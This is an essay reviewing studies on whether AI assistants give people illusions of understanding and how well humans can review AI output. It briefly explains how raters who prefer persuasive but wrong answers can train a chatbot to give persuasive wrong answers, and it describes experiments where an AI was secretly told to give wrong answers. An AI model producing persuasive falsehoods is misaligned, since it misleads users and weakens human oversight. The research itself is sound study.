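discrimination = fall in confidence after sound challenges − fall after unsound ones

The table gives invented results for three people, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Person | Fall after sound challenges | Fall after unsound challenges | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds on to everything | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives way to everyone | 40 | 40 | 0 |
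| Knows what the verdict depends on | 40 | 5 | 35 |

The first person would have done as well as the third in McGuire's test, which used only attacks, and the second would have done as well as the third in a test that used only sound challenges. About 175 people per group would be enough to detect a 0.3 SD difference between any two groups.

If McGuire's results carry over, the second group will be surer of the verdicts than the first but will give way to unsound challenges almost as often. The third group should resist the two objections they have seen answered, and perhaps few others. The fourth group is the hardest to predict. Kapur's work on productive failure suggests that they will understand the verdicts best, but the firefighter experiment suggests that people who have built their own explanation may also be slowest to give it up when soundly challenged. If both are right, trying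 first would make people better at defending true beliefs but worse at abandoning beliefs that have lost their support, and measuring only one of these effects would lead to the wrong advice.

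## Do people notice what they have not understood?

People who know they can't explain a belief can look for the reasons behind it, but people who wrongly think they can explain it are unlikely to look. Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people overestimate how well they understand things, and later found that searching the internet can make them overestimate it more. Experiments with AI mostly suggest the same, but in two of the studies described earlier, people who had used ChatGPT judged its effect on their learning fairly accurately.

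### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. People first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before.

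Suppose someone who uses a zipper every day rates her understanding of how it works as a 5. She then writes that the slider pushes two rows of teeth together, but finds she can't say why the teeth stay together once the slider has passed. Writing the explanation makes her notice a gap that was already there.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People who try to name a country's capital find out at once whether they can, but a vague idea of a mechanism can feel complete until they have to explain it in detail. People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. AI users could similarly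 mistake knowing what to do with an answer for knowing why it is right.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then said they knew less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual account, which is that explaining something exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of that thing. People can't have found gaps in their knowledge of snow by writing about zippers. The attempt may have made them less confident in general, or taught them how much a full explanation requires.

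### Looking things up

In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on whether searching the internet makes people think they know more. In the basic version, some people searched the internet for explanations and others didn't use it. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. When shown a choice of brain scans, they also picked more active ones to represent their own brains, which suggests that they weren't just counting on being able to look up the answers.

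Fisher and his colleagues measured how well people thought they could explain things but not how well they actually could, so nobody could say which group had judged itself more accurately. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) measured both in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*. They asked 166 people questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes, and gave them 15 minutes to write each answer, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. People rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and two raters marked the answers on nearly the same scale.

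After writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.55 points with the internet and 0.25 points without it. The difference (0.16 SD) is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that the internet makes people a little more overconfident about the question they have just looked up.

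Mattes and Pieschl found a larger effect when they showed people the raters' marking guide, which reserved top marks for answers that included all the important parts of a mechanism and showed how those parts depended on one another. With the guide, people judged their internet-assisted answers accurately. The answers were no better, so people had apparently changed their minds about what a good explanation was. Everyone in the main comparison saw the guide in the second half of the experiment, after some practice, but the researchers report similar results from comparing separate groups.

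Other researchers have replicated the finding that searching raises confidence. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their ability to explain more highly. But people who didn't search became just as confident if they saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews made the explanations seem familiar, and that people mistook this familiarity for knowledge.

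The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists six studies in which access to outside information made people think they knew it themselves, and one, by Ferguson and colleagues, that didn't find this. Risko, one of Ferguson's co-authors, describes that experiment in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*. People said whether they knew the answers to trivia questions, and one group had to look up any answer they said they didn't know. That group became less willing to say they knew. Risko suggests that people enjoy finding out the right answer, so they may prefer looking it up to giving an answer that could be wrong.

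### When the answer comes from an AI

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how well people thought they understood something with how well they actually understood it. The study randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots. The first answered like an ordinary chatbot, the second asked people to explain its answer back to it, the third offered counterarguments and plausible wrong answers, and the fourth gave guidance in steps. Everyone used their chatbot to learn about an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle involving coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

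On the first task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. With both measures converted to a 0-to-100 scale, the ordinary chatbot's users rated themselves at 91 and scored 63, while those who explained the answer rated themselves at 83 and scored 79.

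Converting ratings of understanding into predicted scores is rough, because a person who ticks 5 isn't predicting full marks. The researchers also report no clear test of whether the gap between rating and score differed between the groups. The explainers scored 0.74 SD higher on the concept, but this difference could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. The firmest result is from the puzzle, where people with step-by-step guidance scored 1.14 SD higher than users of the ordinary chatbot. This is evidence that guidance improved performance, but not that it helped people judge their own understanding. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the ordinary chatbot made anyone overconfident.

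People can also misjudge work they have done with AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which 698 people solved logical reasoning problems like those on the American law-school admission test. In the first experiment, people with AI scored about 3 points above a standard baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Koch attributes this to people judging their ability by the quality of what they produce, even when much of that quality comes from the AI.

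A more basic kind of self-knowledge is recognising that one doesn't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. A second experiment repeated the first with new people, and the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

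In the last three experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Without AI, no pay for accuracy | With AI, no pay for accuracy | Without AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: advice on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
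| Fourth: advice on request, with the pay rule shown at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Under this pay rule, it makes sense to answer only if one is more than 50 percent likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, people paid for accuracy got 27 percent of the questions right without AI, declined 41 percent, and so got the other 32 percent wrong. With AI they got 16 percent right and 76 percent wrong. The average result over six questions is therefore

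without AI: 6 × 10 × (0.27 − 0.32) = −3 cents

with AI: 6 × 10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −36 cents

People with AI would have done much better by never answering, but they didn't see this because they thought they were probably right. In the third experiment, when accuracy wasn't rewarded, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and anyone used to good answers from chatbots had some reason to trust it. Still, people with AI got fewer questions right than people without it, so some must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. The researchers add that nobody has tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually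 correct. If they did, they would often be right to answer, and being sure of the answer wouldn't mean they thought they understood it.

Ferguson's experiment may have had the opposite result because of when people saw the answer. Before looking up an answer, her participants had to decide whether they knew it. In the last of Marcoccia's experiments, the AI's answer was already on the screen. Once people have seen an answer, they may find it hard to tell what they would have known without it.

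### Score, effort or ability to explain

Melumad and Yun found that participants who read AI summaries felt they had learned less than those who followed web links. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students given ChatGPT estimated on average that it had raised their scores by 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured gain of 5.1. Students who worked without it expected a gain of 25 points. This suggests that people overestimate how much ChatGPT teaches when they haven't just used it to learn something.

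Neither result rules out an illusion of understanding. Melumad and Yun compared how much two groups felt they had learned, but people who correctly feel they learned less than others can still overestimate what they learned. Suppose a person who read a summary can explain three of ten gardening tips but thinks she can explain six, while a person who followed links can explain seven and thinks he can explain eight. She correctly feels that she learned less than he did, but she overestimates herself by three tips and he by only one.

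The students in Contractor and Reyes's study estimated how much ChatGPT had added, not how well they understood CRISPR. Their average guess is also weak evidence of how accurate any one student was. If half had guessed a gain of 20 points and half a loss of 12, the average guess would have been a gain of 4 points, although every student would have been far off. The measured gain is uncertain too.

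People seem to judge their learning by whatever evidence they have. Someone who has read one summary can remember doing very little, which may be why Melumad and Yun's participants weren't fooled about how much they had learned. A student who has just solved twenty problems with a chatbot has a page of right answers. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the Turkish students who practised with ordinary ChatGPT didn't recognise that they had done worse in the exam. People can't tell from their effort or practice score whether they can explain something. They usually have to try explaining it, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, and it helps to know what a good explanation contains.

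This account fits the results, but the studies differ in so many other ways that it remains a guess. An experimenter could test it by having people use an AI and then asking each of them how hard they had worked, what they would score on a test, and how well they could explain the subject. They would then take the test and write an explanation. If the account is right, people should judge their effort most accurately and their ability to explain least accurately.

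### Reasons that nobody goes looking for

If Ines thinks she knows why the evidence about the sports drink is insufficient, she won't ask the assistant why it matters that the trial studied athletes, although it could explain this in a sentence. An assistant makes it easier to get missing reasons, but mostly for people who know they are missing them.

In an experiment by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, most of the 704 participants practised fractions with a chatbot that gave guidance by default and the full solution only if they asked for it. Between problems, some people saw a message that showed how much help they had requested so far, explained what this meant for their skills, and prompted them to reflect on what they understood. The message cut the odds that people would ask for a full solution by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47). Someone who would otherwise have asked half of the time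 would ask about a third of the time. The message also raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by 51 percent, which would take a person from 70 percent correct to about 78.

A separate reward made no detectable difference. It gave people ten points for a right answer without AI or with only general guidance, and one point if they had asked for the full solution. So a message about their own behaviour seems to have helped people more than an incentive did. That suggests they hadn't realised what they were giving up, though the message may also have worked by making them feel judged for asking for answers.

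The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised the same worry about whole fields of research in "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024). Scientists already depend on what their colleagues know, and can mistake it for their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett argued that scientists who trust AI as they trust a colleague could make the same mistake. They might think they understand a phenomenon because an AI predicts it well. They might also think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test. Or they might think AI is objective when it reflects the views of the people who built it and supplied its data.

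If most of a field adopted the same tools, fewer people using other methods would be left to notice what was missing. Science might then "produce more but understand less". Messeri and Crockett were extrapolating from experiments on individuals, including those by Rozenblit, Fisher and Keil, and had no measurements showing that this had happened in any field. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get, partly because people will mistake a trusted source's shallow explanations for deep ones.

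In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether scientists in general suffer from such illusions. He argues that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional know this. He recommends preregistration, which means publishing a prediction before collecting the data, and formal models, which state a theory in mathematics. Turning a vague idea into an equation exposes the gaps in a scientist's understanding, roughly as writing out the steps did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. But scientists can now ask an AI to write the model, and they may then not notice the gaps where they would have got stuck.

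Mathematicians noticed at once that nobody understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can read 17 million lines of code and feel that it all makes sense. A biologist who reads a clear one-page summary of fifty papers has no similar warning that they haven't understood the findings. Researchers could test Messeri and Crockett's claim by asking scientists to rate their understanding of a finding they know only from an AI summary, explain it to a specialist, and then rate themselves again.

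## Does an explanation alongside the answer help?

An AI assistant can show the reasons alongside its answer, even to people who wouldn't look for them. Many AI systems that help people make decisions already do this. People tend to like these explanations, and in some experiments they make better decisions with them while the AI is available. But they may learn nothing from an explanation that comes with the answer, and many experiments don't test how people do without the AI afterward.

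### Which meal has more fat?

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals had more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. On some questions, people had help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. The instructions said it was right most of the time, but it was designed to always be right.

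Each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first, a pre-test, measured what the person already knew. In the second, the intervention, the person got one of the kinds of help under study. The third, a post-test without help, tested whether they could now apply the fact to a new meal. Everyone answered 24 questions about eight facts, in mixed order. The researchers randomly assigned each fact to a kind of help, and each person tried every kind in their experiment.

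The researchers measured learning as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

learning = (post-test score − pre-test score) / (1 − pre-test score)

Someone who got one of three facts right on the pre-test and two of three later would score (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. If a person's score fell, the researchers divided the fall by the pre-test score instead.

Two kinds of help without AI served as comparisons. For some facts, people answered and then saw only whether they were right. For others, they also saw the same one-sentence explanation that the assistant gave. The table shows the average learning scores.

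| What the assistant gave | With the assistant | After "right" or "wrong" only | After "right" or "wrong" and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer and an explanation, before the person chose | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Its answer and an explanation, after the person chose | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Only an explanation, before the person chose | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In the first experiment, 251 people saw the assistant's answer and explanation before choosing. This improved their choices at the time, but they learned no more than when they only found out whether they were right. People did learn from the same explanation when it came as feedback, so it was clear enough to learn from. According to Trattner's theory, knowing that the assistant could be wrong should have made people check its answers, but that knowledge was apparently not enough.

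In the second experiment, 268 people chose a meal first, then saw the assistant's answer and explanation and could change their minds. Their final choices were better than their first ones, but again they learned no more than from being told only "right" or "wrong".

In the third, 221 people saw only an explanation, for example that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and had to work out for themselves which meal to choose. The explanation clearly improved their choices, and they learned about as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment with new people (their paper gives both 300 and 270 as the number) and reached the same conclusions.

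They suggest that someone who has the answer can act on it without thinking about the explanation, while someone who has only the explanation must use it to reach an answer. They took the idea from research on navigation, in which Dey and colleagues showed people where they were on a map, with or without arrows for each turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more.

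The second experiment seems to conflict with the research on trying a problem before getting the solution, but the people who learned from feedback had also answered first. Unlike the assistant's users, they knew for certain whether they had been right, and Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice. Picking one of two meals also takes only seconds, so it prepares people for an explanation much less than the two lessons Kapur's pupils spent inventing a measure of consistency.

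No single experiment tested the explanation alone against the answer and explanation together, so comparing the two means comparing different groups of people. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. The replication used only volunteers, which makes this difference less of a concern. The screen design could also have affected the results, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the other two.

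The whole test took about six minutes, so it couldn't measure retention. The reasons were also very simple. Applying a fact about avocados to a new meal is a form of transfer, but it takes much less understanding than seeing why it matters who took part in a trial.

### Why the tempting answer is wrong

An explanation may also fail because it doesn't address what the reader was thinking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and flexibility and enjoys indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends Pilates.

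An ordinary explanation listed the advantages of Pilates: it is gentle enough for Natalie, improves strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. A contrastive explanation compared Pilates with resistance training, which many people choose and which might build more muscle but would do less for her flexibility. The researchers predicted such mistaken choices using a simple model trained on the choices of people who had worked without AI.

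In the experiment, 628 American adults answered five questions alone, 14 with one of five kinds of help, and then five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help during practice | Correct answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's answer with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI's answer contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
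| AI's answer contrasted with the person's own choice, which they made first | 43% |
| AI's answer contrasted with a likely mistake | 47% |

People who read about a likely mistake scored 8 percentage points higher (0.35 SD, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 0.60) than people who read ordinary explanations. The scores in the last three rows are too close to show whether the alternative has to be a likely mistake, or whether people should choose first.

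The lead over people without AI is less trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than 20 percent of the practice questions right, but only from the groups with AI. In earlier tests, people without AI had averaged only 30 percent, so the group without AI probably kept some weak participants who would have been excluded from the other groups. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, because the same rule applied to both.

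The result suggests that people can learn from an explanation even when the answer comes with it. It also fits Mill's view that a person has to know why the rival opinion fails, because the contrastive explanation gives people that reason when they are most likely to need it.

The contrastive explanations didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes, however. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 practice questions, and people followed its wrong advice 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its answer with another wrong one, so it couldn't lead people to the right answer.

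In an earlier study, from 2021, Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people overrelied on AI less when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They studied decisions made with the AI, so their results don't show whether people learn more by committing first. In the exercise experiment, committing first didn't reduce overreliance. The researchers think this was because the AI's explanation gave reasons against the specific answer each person had chosen, which made it more persuasive.

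### Part of the answer and none of the reasons

Two experiments with logic puzzles tested partial answers without explanations. People had to put six objects in order using a set of clues, and could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where some of the objects belonged. The AI was always right. Everyone solved puzzles without AI before and after this stage.

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that revealed one object's position with an AI that revealed three. The experiment had 132 participants, and those with AI could ask it for help once per puzzle. On the later puzzles, people who had been offered three positions did about as well as people who had never had AI. Those who had been offered only one did worse, though this could be chance. The researchers suggest that a single position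 interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

The AI that revealed three positions may have widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. Afterwards, people who started in the stronger half placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, and those who started in the weaker half placed 2.63. Without AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. Each half had only about 20 people, so the larger gap is uncertain. The weaker half asked for help on 37 percent of puzzles, compared with 22 percent for the stronger half, and was more confident of having found a strategy.

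The researchers then looked at 24 people who had asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles, and matched them with people who had started out equally good but never asked. The heavy users later placed 4.15 of six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the matched non-users placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. Light users did no worse than their matches. But two people with the same starting score can learn at different rates, and the slower learner may ask for more help.

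A follow-up with 124 people in Wu, Belem and colleagues' *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) avoids this problem by varying the price of help at random. People asked for help about seven times on average when it was cheap and three times when it was expensive. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32 with cheap help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.95 with no AI. This order is what we would expect if help reduces learning, but the difference between cheap help and no AI passed only a lenient statistical test.

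Improvement was more closely related to how long people worked before asking for help than to how often they asked. One extra minute of working alone, out of the 20 minutes when help was available, was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy later. People chose when to ask, so this doesn't show that waiting caused the improvement.

### Better decisions while the AI is present

Gajos and Mamykina's result gives us reason to doubt that people learned from the explanations in older experiments where explanations seemed to work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the fat content of food with help from an AI. Those who got explanations with its recommendations trusted the AI more and were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who got no explanations. But people made these judgements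 with the advice in front of them, so they may have learned no more than the people in the first meal experiment.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, turned explanations into questions. For the sports drink, an explanation might say that the evidence is insufficient because the trial studied athletes. A question might ask whether a benefit to trained athletes means that people who don't exercise will benefit too. 204 people judged whether divisive statements were logically valid, with help from a system that was always right. They spotted flawed statements better with questions than with explanations or with no help. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the project took place, the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

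The system supplied the questions, so this experiment doesn't show that people learned to ask them. Danry later helped lead the four-week study of fake news described earlier, in which talking to a chatbot left people no better at judging new items without its help.

Whether explanations improve decisions also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with an AI's answers, six of which were right. Each person saw the answers in one of four forms.

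| What people saw | Questions answered correctly | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Its answer and how likely it thought each option was | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Its answer and reasons written by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Its answer and reasons written by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

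People who read the language model's reasons accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, so they weren't just being swayed by fluent writing. But they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The experts' reasons came from an earlier study and may have fit these answers less well, so the result doesn't show that models generally explain better than experts. Each group also had only 20 people.

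Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment, with 100 people, those who read a language model's reasons corrected 16 percent of its mistakes, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

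People can probably check a written explanation more easily when the question is also in words. An LSAT explanation refers to sentences that the reader can reread, whereas a description of a visual pattern can sound right without matching the shapes. None of these experiments tested people later without AI, so they may have learned nothing about logic despite the large gain on the LSAT questions.

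### What it costs to make people think

Users like explanations, but they are less keen on designs that make them do some of the work first. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used an AI to assess claims rated explanations about half a standard deviation more helpful than no explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people who had to choose before seeing the AI's answer felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than people who were immediately shown that answer contrasted with a likely mistake.

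How competent people felt also didn't correlate with how much they had learned, so a company that chose between designs by asking users how they felt could easily pick one that teaches them less. Buçinca and colleagues cite other studies where designs that demanded more thought took people longer. But these drawbacks aren't inevitable. People who saw the contrast with a likely mistake felt freer than those who read ordinary explanations, and they were about as accurate during practice.

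Experts may have less use for questions that prompt them to think. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added questions to the predictions of a tool for choosing chronic back pain treatments. One asked whether the prediction had changed the clinician's initial judgement, and why. Six spine specialists generally thought such questions wouldn't help them much, because they already considered the factors involved or thought them unimportant. But they thought the questions might remind them to check something at the end of a long day, or stop novices from following the tool without thinking. The researchers collected only opinions and didn't measure whether anyone learned more or made better decisions.

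A tool can also withhold the answer, as the hint-giving tutors did. But Maier and colleagues cite research in which this discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. They also note that people may get around such restrictions by using an unrestricted assistant. In their fractions experiment, described earlier, they showed people messages about their requests instead of restricting the assistant.

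On the test without AI, people who had seen the messages solved about 66 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for people who had the assistant without the messages and 65 percent for people who had practised without AI. At best, the messages prevented a loss but didn't make the assistant better than practising alone. Even that is uncertain, because although the improvement passed a one-sided test, the margin of error runs from a 2 percent fall in the odds of success to a 133 percent rise. People who had seen the messages also predicted their own scores no more accurately, which counts against the idea that the messages worked by showing people how little they had understood.

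The assistant without the messages did no detectable harm in this experiment. Fewer than 40 percent of the people who had it asked for a full solution, and nearly a third never used it. By comparison, in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 61 percent of the people with a chatbot said they had used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for the solution may have discouraged some people.

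Some designs also seem to help certain people more than others. In the third meal experiment and its replication, people who enjoy effortful thinking had an average learning score of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for people who enjoy it less. In the exercise experiment, the contrast with a likely mistake was more helpful to people who readily consider other points of view, who scored 52 percent on the final test, than to those who don't, who scored 42 percent. Enjoying effortful thinking made no clear difference in that experiment, and it didn't change the effect of Maier and colleagues' messages.

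Participants in these experiments got their help from a single assistant. Outside an experiment, someone who gets only an explanation can paste the question into another chatbot and get the answer in seconds. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design example based partly on Danry's work, warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. Such a test would have to let users open another chatbot to show whether a design still teaches people when they are free to avoid it.

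## Can reviewers judge AI work whose reasons they do not grasp?

Some people check AI answers as part of their job. Programmers review AI-written code before it goes into a product, and raters at AI companies compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Developers use the raters' choices to train the chatbot. They typically fit a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer persuasive but wrong answers to dull but correct ones, the chatbot learns to give persuasive wrong answers.

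Reviewing AI work is harder when the reviewers couldn't do the work themselves. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to supervise systems that may outperform them on the task being judged. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that we want AI's help where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but we need that judgement to know whether the AI is right.

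### Unchecked answers and lost expertise

Getting answers from AI could weaken review in two ways. Reviewers who know enough to find an error may accept the answer without checking it. Over the years, fewer people may also learn enough to find errors even when they check.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 contain errors. If reviewers check a share *c* of the outputs, chosen at random, and spot a share *s* of the errors in those they check, then on average

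errors caught = 50 × c × s

The table applies this to some invented figures.

| | Spot 70% of errors in what they check | Spot 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Check 80% of outputs | 28 | 20 |
| Check 30% of outputs | 10.5 | 7.5 |

Reviewers who check 30 percent of outputs and spot half of the errors in them catch only 7 or 8 of the 50 errors. A manager could order them to go back to checking 80 percent, but they would still catch only 20, because they would not have regained the expertise to spot more than half.

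A better AI could make up for worse reviewers. If only 10 outputs contained errors, the weakest reviewers in the table would let 8 or 9 of them through, compared with the 22 that the strongest reviewers let through when 50 outputs contained errors. This is an improvement if the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones and someone can still tell how many there are.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which was mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, and then expect people to take over when the automation fails. But operators who only watch a process lose the skill of running it, and nobody can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. She suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on operators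 who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

There is little evidence yet on whether reviewers of AI work are losing expertise in this way. Endoscopists' detection rates fell after their clinics introduced AI, but the fall may have had other causes. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers were worse at diagnosing errors after using AI, but the programmers had used it for only about half an hour. There is much more evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI.

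### Wrong answers that people could have caught

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

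In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification for each.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted ChatGPT on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. Those with access to ChatGPT were more confident in their answers than those without it, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, although about half of the advice was wrong.

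The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent shows overreliance in the strict sense, because people got puzzles wrong that they would have solved alone. Even so, most people would be better off with this AI than without it. If it is wrong on a share *w* of puzzles, and people treat it as they did in the experiment, they solve

71.0 × (1 − w) + 31.5 × w percent

This falls to 45.8 percent only when *w* is about 0.64, so the AI would have to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time before people did better without it. That is good enough for someone who just wants answers, but a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Review therefore depends on how well people do when the AI is wrong.

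Shaw and Nave then tried to make people more careful. In an experiment with 450 people, they paid some of them for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. When these people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. But they also did better on a puzzle without AI, solving it 64.2 percent of the time compared with 42.4. The cost of wrong advice was therefore

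with pay and feedback: 64.2 − 45.5 = 18.7 percentage points

without them: 42.4 − 30.7 = 11.7 percentage points

Each person did only one puzzle without AI, so the two losses may not really differ. Pay and feedback seem to have made people work harder on everything, but there is no sign that they made wrong advice less harmful. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film details, paying people for accuracy led them to consult the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, but they still got fewer right than people who had no AI.

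### An adviser with a bad record

Reviewers seldom find out straight away whether they were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, and the table shows how often they switched to its answer.

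| Question in the last conversation | Told the right answer after each conversation? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had got right and felt sure about (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
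| One the student had got right and felt sure about (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference to how often people followed its advice. Students in the second experiment followed the AI that was always wrong as often as the one that was always right, even though they rated it as making more mistakes.

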